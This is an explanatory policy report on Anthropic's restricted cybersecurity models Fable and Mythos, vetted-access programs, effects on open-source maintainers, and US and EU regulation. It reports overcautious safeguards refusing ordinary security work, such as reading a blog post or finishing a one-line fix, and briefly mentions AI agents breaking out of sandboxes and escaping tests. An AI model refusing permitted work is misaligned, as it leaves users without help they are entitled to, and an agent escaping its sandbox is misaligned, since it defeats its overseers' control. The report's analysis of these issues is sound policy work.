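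### Complaints about Fable and the price of an exemption

Researchers complained about Fable 5's safeguards within a day of its release. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who said the model refused even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, who works for an AI security startup, said that asking for secure code could get a user switched to the older Opus 4.8. He still thought it better to start with strict safeguards and relax them later. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

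Anthropic has since relaxed its cybersecurity safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that most of the earlier blocks did nothing to prevent harm.

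Limits on access also affect people who do no security work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent, according to the software vendor Waxell. The two models differ only in their safeguards, so Fable's stricter ones reduced its successes by about one in twelve.

Vetted access removes many of the blocks, but users have to apply for it. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The developer objected to waiting days for approval, handing over an identity document and letting Anthropic keep records of the work. However, Anthropic lets organizations that are already exempt from record-keeping use that exemption for internal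 work in the vetted-access program.

Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is reasonable for planned work but too slow for an emergency. In an intrusion at an internet provider that Microsoft studied, the attacker reached three more servers within 13 minutes. Security teams therefore need to apply before an incident occurs.

Some people can't get the access they need at all. An independent researcher can't apply for Red Team Access, the tier for writing exploits. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A firm approved to test its own systems must apply again to cover work for clients. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the program to banks' identity checks and notes that it rules out anonymous research.

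Approved users also complain that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news article. It cites Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group, who says researchers can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions push law-abiding professionals toward Chinese open-weight models. Confidentiality is another reason to switch. Crowdfense, which trades in undisclosed flaws, runs its exploit work locally partly because a leaked zero-day could cost it a fortune.

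### Organizations without a place

Project Glasswing began mainly with large technology companies. Power, water and healthcare were underrepresented until the June expansion (ChatAI, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos AI Cybersecurity Model Across 15 Countries*, 2026). New members had to meet Anthropic's security criteria (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). These criteria make it harder for thieves to reach the model through a careless member, but they also exclude organizations with poor security, which may need the most help.

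A hospital in a country with no Glasswing partner still gets Microsoft's Windows updates, but nobody at Microsoft will look for vulnerabilities in the hospital's own appointment system or in the software a city uses to collect local taxes. Schneier on Security recommends giving access to specialists in areas such as medical devices and industrial controls, and to researchers who work in less prominent languages.

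A hospital or local government also needs someone to act on what the model finds. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a program that provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to people who defend power grids, water systems and transport. The company also promised to help protect government systems. It admitted that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

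*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that AI agents could make penetration testing affordable for organizations that can't pay for it now. Anthropic's rules limit that benefit, because an organization without its own testing team has to hire an approved firm and so can't save money by having the model do the testing.

Not having Mythos had become a fairly small disadvantage by November, at least for finding flaws. Pogorelec reports that in Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published flaws, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 percent with its safeguards off. Customers using Opus with safeguards on would probably find fewer. Both scores may also be inflated by flaws that appeared in the models' training data. Large customers could close much of the gap by having Mythos scan their code through Claude Security.

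### What open-source maintainers received

Open-source maintainers have to deal with flaws that other people find using AI models, whether or not the maintainers have access to the same models. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that in February 2026 he described a stream of worthless AI-written reports, but also AI tools that found flaws other tools had missed. The worthless reports had led curl to stop paying for reported flaws. By about March, Stenberg was dealing with what *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) calls "high quality chaos".

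Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, noticed the same change and said it took about a month for open-source projects to go from receiving obviously bad AI-written reports to good ones. A good report takes more work than a bad one because someone has to understand the flaw and write a fix. Stenberg was spending hours a day on reports before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so restricting that model could not have prevented that work.

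Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed the contract but never received access. Someone else eventually used the model to scan curl for him, as he recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team judged three to be false alarms, one an ordinary bug, and one a real vulnerability of low severity. The report also described about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

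Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Those tools had already found the easier bugs, so comparing them with Mythos Preview understates Mythos Preview's ability. Curl is also one of the most thoroughly examined programs of its kind. Mythos Preview added little for curl at that point, but a neglected project could have gained much more.

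Anthropic's $4 million for open-source security groups is a small sum for this problem. Split among the more than 1,000 projects Anthropic scanned, it would pay for about a week of a programmer's time on each. Since October, Anthropic has also offered open-source projects free regular scans by its strongest models. These could save maintainers the work of searching for vulnerabilities, but maintainers would still have to check and fix what the scans find.

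### Advertising or a warning

After seeing the curl results, Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". NewsX reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to a post by AISLE with "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", which would mean that the people making the claims believed them. *Against credulous AI hype* suggests that, ahead of its initial public offering, Anthropic may have had a financial motive to create excitement about a model that wasn't ready for release.

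In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity. He still thought Anthropic's caution was justified, even though the restriction shut him out too. Respected people outside Anthropic, including Kroah-Hartman and Stenberg, had already noticed how good AI-written reports had become. Willison also found the fix for the OpenBSD flaw in OpenBSD's public code, where the surrounding lines were about 27 years old. This supported one of Anthropic's examples, but not its claim of thousands of serious flaws.

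Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview may have been good advertising, but later tests support its claim that the model had unusual skills. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that evaluations by the US government and academic researchers ranked the model well ahead of the strongest public models. LeCun was wrong if he meant that those skills were imaginary. However, the tests don't show that a general release would have done more harm than good, which was Anthropic's reason for holding the model back.

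Anthropic's defenders argue the restriction was costly and therefore probably sincere. The podcast host Rob Wiblin thought selling the model widely could have raised Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype* objects that he gave no source for the estimate. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve so many customers, since it had too little for Fable two months later.

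Restricting access makes the dispute hard to settle. Schneier on Security compares Anthropic's announcement to a highlight reel because it left out how often the model raised false alarms. Outsiders couldn't measure that without access to the model. Anthropic also chose the members of Glasswing, and many are large companies with strong security teams, so if they fixed more flaws than other organizations, they might have done so without Mythos.

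Fable 5 is public, but its safeguards make it hard for outsiders to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable answered itself and 17.6 percent on tasks its safeguards sent to Opus 4.8. A tester who leaves the safeguards on is therefore partly measuring Opus. Turning them off requires Anthropic's permission, and the results then describe a version that the public can't use.

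### Who should decide who gets protected first

Schneier on Security accepts that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but objects to a private company deciding alone which critical systems get protected first. If the company overlooks a hospital's software, patients who had no say in the decision suffer the consequences. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) similarly objects that when only a vendor's chosen partners have a model, the benefits are narrow and outsiders can't reproduce the results. It favors giving verified defenders access, as in OpenAI's program, which includes thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

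One response is to involve the government, as Anthropic does when it reviews applications for Specialized Access. Governments answer to voters, but they can still restrict access badly. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter protesting the US government's decision in June to bar foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). LeCun, who had dismissed the alarm about Mythos in April, compared the ban to outlawing the printing press (TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026)). A foreign hospital that relies on an American model could lose access overnight.

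Anthropic could also publish its criteria, as it now does for the Cyber Verification Program, so that applicants know what evidence they need and outsiders can criticize the rules. But Anthropic would still write the criteria and decide who meets them. Schneier on Security therefore proposes independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

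If Anthropic has room for only some of the qualified applicants, it could draw lots and admit the rest in later rounds. This would prevent it from favoring its customers. It would also let researchers compare similar organizations with and without the model, which they can't do when Anthropic picks the members. Anthropic could still admit operators of the most important infrastructure first and draw lots for the remaining places.

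### When broad access favors defenders

Some security experts think defenders gain more than attackers when both have the same tool. A software maker that fixes a flaw can protect all its users at once, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately. Anthropic partly agrees. It thinks Fable should be allowed to find flaws that other widely available models can find, but aims to block searches for flaws only Fable can find.

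Whether broad access helps depends on how many flaws defenders can fix. In an invented example, a program has 100 flaws. An older model finds each flaw half the time, and a new one finds it 90 percent of the time. Attackers and defenders search independently, and a flaw remains dangerous if attackers find it and defenders don't fix it.

| Who has the new model | Dangerous flaws if defenders fix all they find | Dangerous flaws if they fix half |
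|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | 38 |
| Defenders only | 5 | 28 |
| Everyone | 9 | 50 |

Giving the new model only to defenders produces the best result. But if a volunteer project is left out of a restricted release, the first row applies, because neither the project nor its attackers have the new model. Giving everyone the model would reduce the number of dangerous flaws from 25 to 9 if the volunteers can fix everything they find, but increase it from 38 to 50 if they can fix only half. In this example, broad access helps the project only if the volunteers fix more than about 71 percent of the flaws they find.

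By late May, open-source maintainers had patched 14 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, though many of the reports were new. Large companies that can fix code quickly and update it automatically are more likely to benefit from broad access. Small projects might need paid help with repairs before they benefit.

Attackers and defenders with the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, which favors defenders who can fix them. But attackers gain if they search first or if users are slow to install the fixes. Access also helps only those defenders who use the model, and a local government with no security staff may not.

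The argument that access limits hurt defenders is strongest for finding flaws, because defenders can fix the flaws they find. It is much weaker for helping malware avoid detection. Defenders use that help to test their security products, but Anthropic judges that attackers gain far more from it.

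## What governments require and propose

Anthropic alone decided who would get Mythos Preview first. Governments have since become more involved in such decisions. As of early December 2026, the European Commission can restrict a powerful model under a law written partly for that purpose. No US federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing such a model. The US government relies mainly on voluntary testing, although in June it used export controls to force two models offline.

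### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this risk. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model.

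A Code of Practice fills in the details of the EU AI Act and lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks that developers have to assess. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts. But the Commission has indicated that, for companies that signed the code, it will focus enforcement on whether they follow it. Companies that didn't sign still have to meet the Act's duties in some other way.

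The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission could inspect models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The investigations would concern AI agents that escaped from tests, not misuse by threat actors. The Commission has apparently not yet restricted a model to keep attackers from using it.

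### Voluntary testing in the United States

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a broader process specifically for cyber capabilities.

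*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

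The 30 days could shorten the defenders' head start. Suppose attackers can get an equivalent model six months after a developer finishes its own, and half of the unpatched systems install a fix every two months. If defenders have to wait a month for the government's tests, about 18 percent of systems are still exposed when attackers get their model, compared with 12.5 percent if defenders start at once. The delay would be shorter if the government tested the model while the developer was still testing it.

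In August, leading AI companies agreed to a further voluntary framework at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the framework and that smaller labs were unhappy. The White House's task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

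### How Commerce stopped two models

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline without a law requiring licenses for model releases. In a letter sent ten days after the executive order, it required Anthropic to get an export license before giving any foreign person access to the models, even its own foreign employees in the United States.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes two legal grounds for the letter. One is a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave the concern about military intelligence some factual basis, but found no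 precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person.

The department also treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department may have lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, so a court may never have to decide the question.

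The Commerce Department eased the restrictions on June 26 by letting certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. The same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners. That developer could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models offline.

Five Democratic senators complained about this way of making decisions. Their letter, described in the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), supported action against misuse but warned that unpredictable limits could push customers toward Chinese models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) points out that, without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no alternative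 to private, one-off orders. Several members of Congress have proposed such rules.

### Three proposals in Congress

None of the three main federal proposals was law in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on whether a developer has to wait for a decision. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

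| Proposal | Is approval required before release? | Who tests the model? | How could the government stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Yes | Independent verification organizations | By withholding approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No | Independent verification organizations | By acting against a model it finds dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | The model must meet government standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking the release or issuing an emergency order |

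Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The executive order explicitly rules out licensing, though their description may be fair as an account of the pressure on developers. Under a law, developers would at least know whether they could refuse.

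The SAFE AI Act would let government evaluators test models before companies use them internally and before release. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Open-weight models have recently taken only four to seven months to catch up in cybersecurity, so the model that prompted the law might have open-weight equivalents well before the law's testing rules applied.

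The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Trahan has since revised, would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The risk would have to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court.

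Under these rules, the government would have had trouble justifying a final order against Fable 5. Under the July text, help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", and Anthropic found that less capable models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do. But a provisional order could have covered the whole 18-day shutdown. The Secretary would normally have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem first, which might have made the shutdown unnecessary.

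Earlier bills contained similar powers. A 2025 proposal by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a program run by the Department of Energy (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). A July 2026 House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The three newest proposals would instead leave stronger state laws in place.

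### Closed, vetted and open-weight models

The same rule can have very different effects depending on how a developer releases a model:

| Rule | Closed model on general release | Vetted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can restrict it after release | The same, if the developer offers it in the EU | The Commission can restrict the offer but can't retrieve copies |
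| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government testing first | The government can also help choose the partners | Voluntary testing before publication |
| Export-control letter | Can cut off foreign users | Can exempt chosen partners, as with Mythos 5 | Could delay an American developer, but does little after publication |
| MONITOR Act | Approval first | Depends on whether limited access counts as a release | Approval is the last effective control |
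| FRONTIER Act | An order can suspend the service | The same, and in the July version also covers internal use | An order can stop the developer's downloads but not other people's |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Testing and a possible block first | The same, since testing starts before internal use | Testing before publication is the last effective control |

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a regulator has to decide on an open-weight model before there is any evidence of how attackers will use it. Approval requirements therefore add the most protection for such models.

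Foreign open-weight models are the hardest to control. The AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU, and the July FRONTIER text covers developers in "interstate or foreign commerce". A government can fine a company that has customers or property in its jurisdiction. But Z.ai or Moonshot could publish weights from China, and an attacker anywhere could download them. American approval would mostly determine whether law-abiding American companies could use such a model.

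The July FRONTIER text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets the regulator raise that number, but does not mention lowering it. A developer that trains more efficiently, or copies a stronger model by training on its answers, might produce a dangerous model below the threshold. The executive order's direct test of cyber ability addresses this risk better, but someone has to run the test on every model that could plausibly be dangerous, while developers can count operations themselves.

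### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes their concern that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are adopting models that could take years to remove. The chairs also want the United States to develop more of its own open models.

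This recommendation aims to protect the people who use the models. A power company might reasonably worry that a Chinese model contains a hidden weakness, or that it will come to depend on a supplier it doesn't trust. The ban would not affect a ransomware gang's access to the same model, because the gang doesn't need a federal contract. The ban could also hurt some defenders. A contractor investigating a break-in couldn't switch to GLM-5.2, as Hugging Face did, and would need an American model that could do the same job.

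More American open models would give defenders that choice, but attackers could download them too. Acting on the recommendation therefore also requires deciding which abilities American developers should release in open models.

### Amodei's principles and the case against approval

Dario Amodei has asked for stronger regulation than the executive order provides. In June he wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's framework from the same month would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The framework lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among four catastrophic risks.

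In November, alongside Anthropic's voluntary release pause, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Developers have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Models undergo testing and auditing.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems by themselves.
5. Governments and companies pace the frontier, so that capabilities don't outrun safety work.

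The first three could directly improve decisions about cyber misuse, while the fourth mainly concerns control of AI development. For the fifth, Amodei suggested either limiting the computing power for AI research or blocking new training and deployment until suitable safeguards exist. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers blocking because it rewards companies for building safer technology. A new law could let a federal center decide when a pause is necessary.

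Anthropic has already brought in outside evaluators, so a law that required them would require less change from it than from a rival that had not. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, and a blocking power would apply to Anthropic too, as it learned in June. But this difference is a reason for Congress to get advice on the rules from companies that would have to change more.

Opponents of mandatory approval think it would slow useful technology and would not keep up with new risks. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025) argues that tort law, which makes people pay for harm they could reasonably have prevented, suits AI better than "static regulations or licensure". Startups also dispute that revenue thresholds protect them from compliance burdens, according to Lawfare.

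Tort law could give developers a reason to improve safeguards without making defenders wait for a permit. But it works poorly for many cyberattacks because the victim often can't tell which model the attacker used, and a court may blame the criminal rather than the developer. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for "unintended actions" their models take against others. That wording fits an agent that escapes from a test much better than a model that gives an extortionist the help they asked for.

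The most serious difficulty for any approval system is that refusing to approve a model does little good once attackers can download an equally capable foreign one. The rules could account for this by requiring the regulator to reconsider a refusal whenever an equivalent model becomes available.

### The evidence a regulator would need

To make such a judgment, a regulator would have to test a new model alongside the best one attackers can already download. It would have to run the tests with the new model's safeguards off, to see what the model adds if they fail, and with them on, to see how easily they fail. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, performs similarly to Mythos 5 on simulated networks, which would be a strong argument against withholding another model because of skills at that level. It wouldn't settle whether to withhold a model that was much better at building exploits.

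Thirty days is enough for many automated tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. A trial that compares people with and without the model would take longer to organize, so the regulator would have to prepare tasks and recruit participants in advance. The regulator would also need to know how quickly defenders can use extra time. It could get this information from the clearinghouse that the executive order directed the Treasury to set up to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

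The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns about CAISI's capacity to test models. It examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and developers may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, some models would be released before testing was finished. If the law instead made developers wait, understaffing would delay models that defenders need.

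Independent organizations could add evaluation capacity, but they might be reluctant to fail a client. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire their own verification organizations, which the government would license. Congress would get annual reports on whether these organizations were independent of the AI industry. Government evaluators avoid that conflict of interest, but they may face political pressure. Classified tests are harder for developers to train for and for outsiders to criticize.

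### Whether companies must report misuse

California and New York require AI companies to report some very serious incidents, but no US federal law specifically requires them to report hackers they find among their users. California's SB 53 created a channel for reporting severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations (TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025)). New York's RAISE Act is similar. Both laws tie reportable incidents to actual harm such as death, injury or loss of property, while a federal draft from June did not (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

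Most of the attacks Anthropic has described would probably fall below these laws' thresholds. If GTG-2002 had collected $500,000, its highest reported demand, from each of the 17 organizations, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of the $1 billion threshold in the July FRONTIER text. That text would also require reports of stolen model weights, but a criminal who uses a stolen API key doesn't get the weights. An AI company could therefore comply without telling the regulator about an intrusion campaign like the ones in its own threat reports.

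The European Commission interprets "serious incidents" to include cybersecurity breaches. The Institute for Law & AI finds this reading persuasive because incident reports are meant to help regulators learn what AI companies know about risks. It is less clear whether a criminal's break-in at another company counts when a model helped with only part of it. Until a court rules, companies have to rely on the Commission's guidelines and the voluntary code.

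In July, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced another American proposal, the bipartisan Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would let AI developers share information about security threats, including attempts to copy models, with some protection against anti-competitive behavior. This could help a company recognize an attacker whom a competitor has just banned. The SAFE AI Act outline would go further and require incident reports to the government.

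Any requirement to report AI misuse needs a clear definition of what must be reported. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable incident under a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. If the definition for AI misuse is too broad, companies will report every suspicious request for malware, and the regulator will struggle to find the important cases. Congress could instead require a prompt, confidential report when a company has good evidence that a user broke into someone's network. For lesser misuse, it could require quarterly totals, along with any changes to the company's detection tools.
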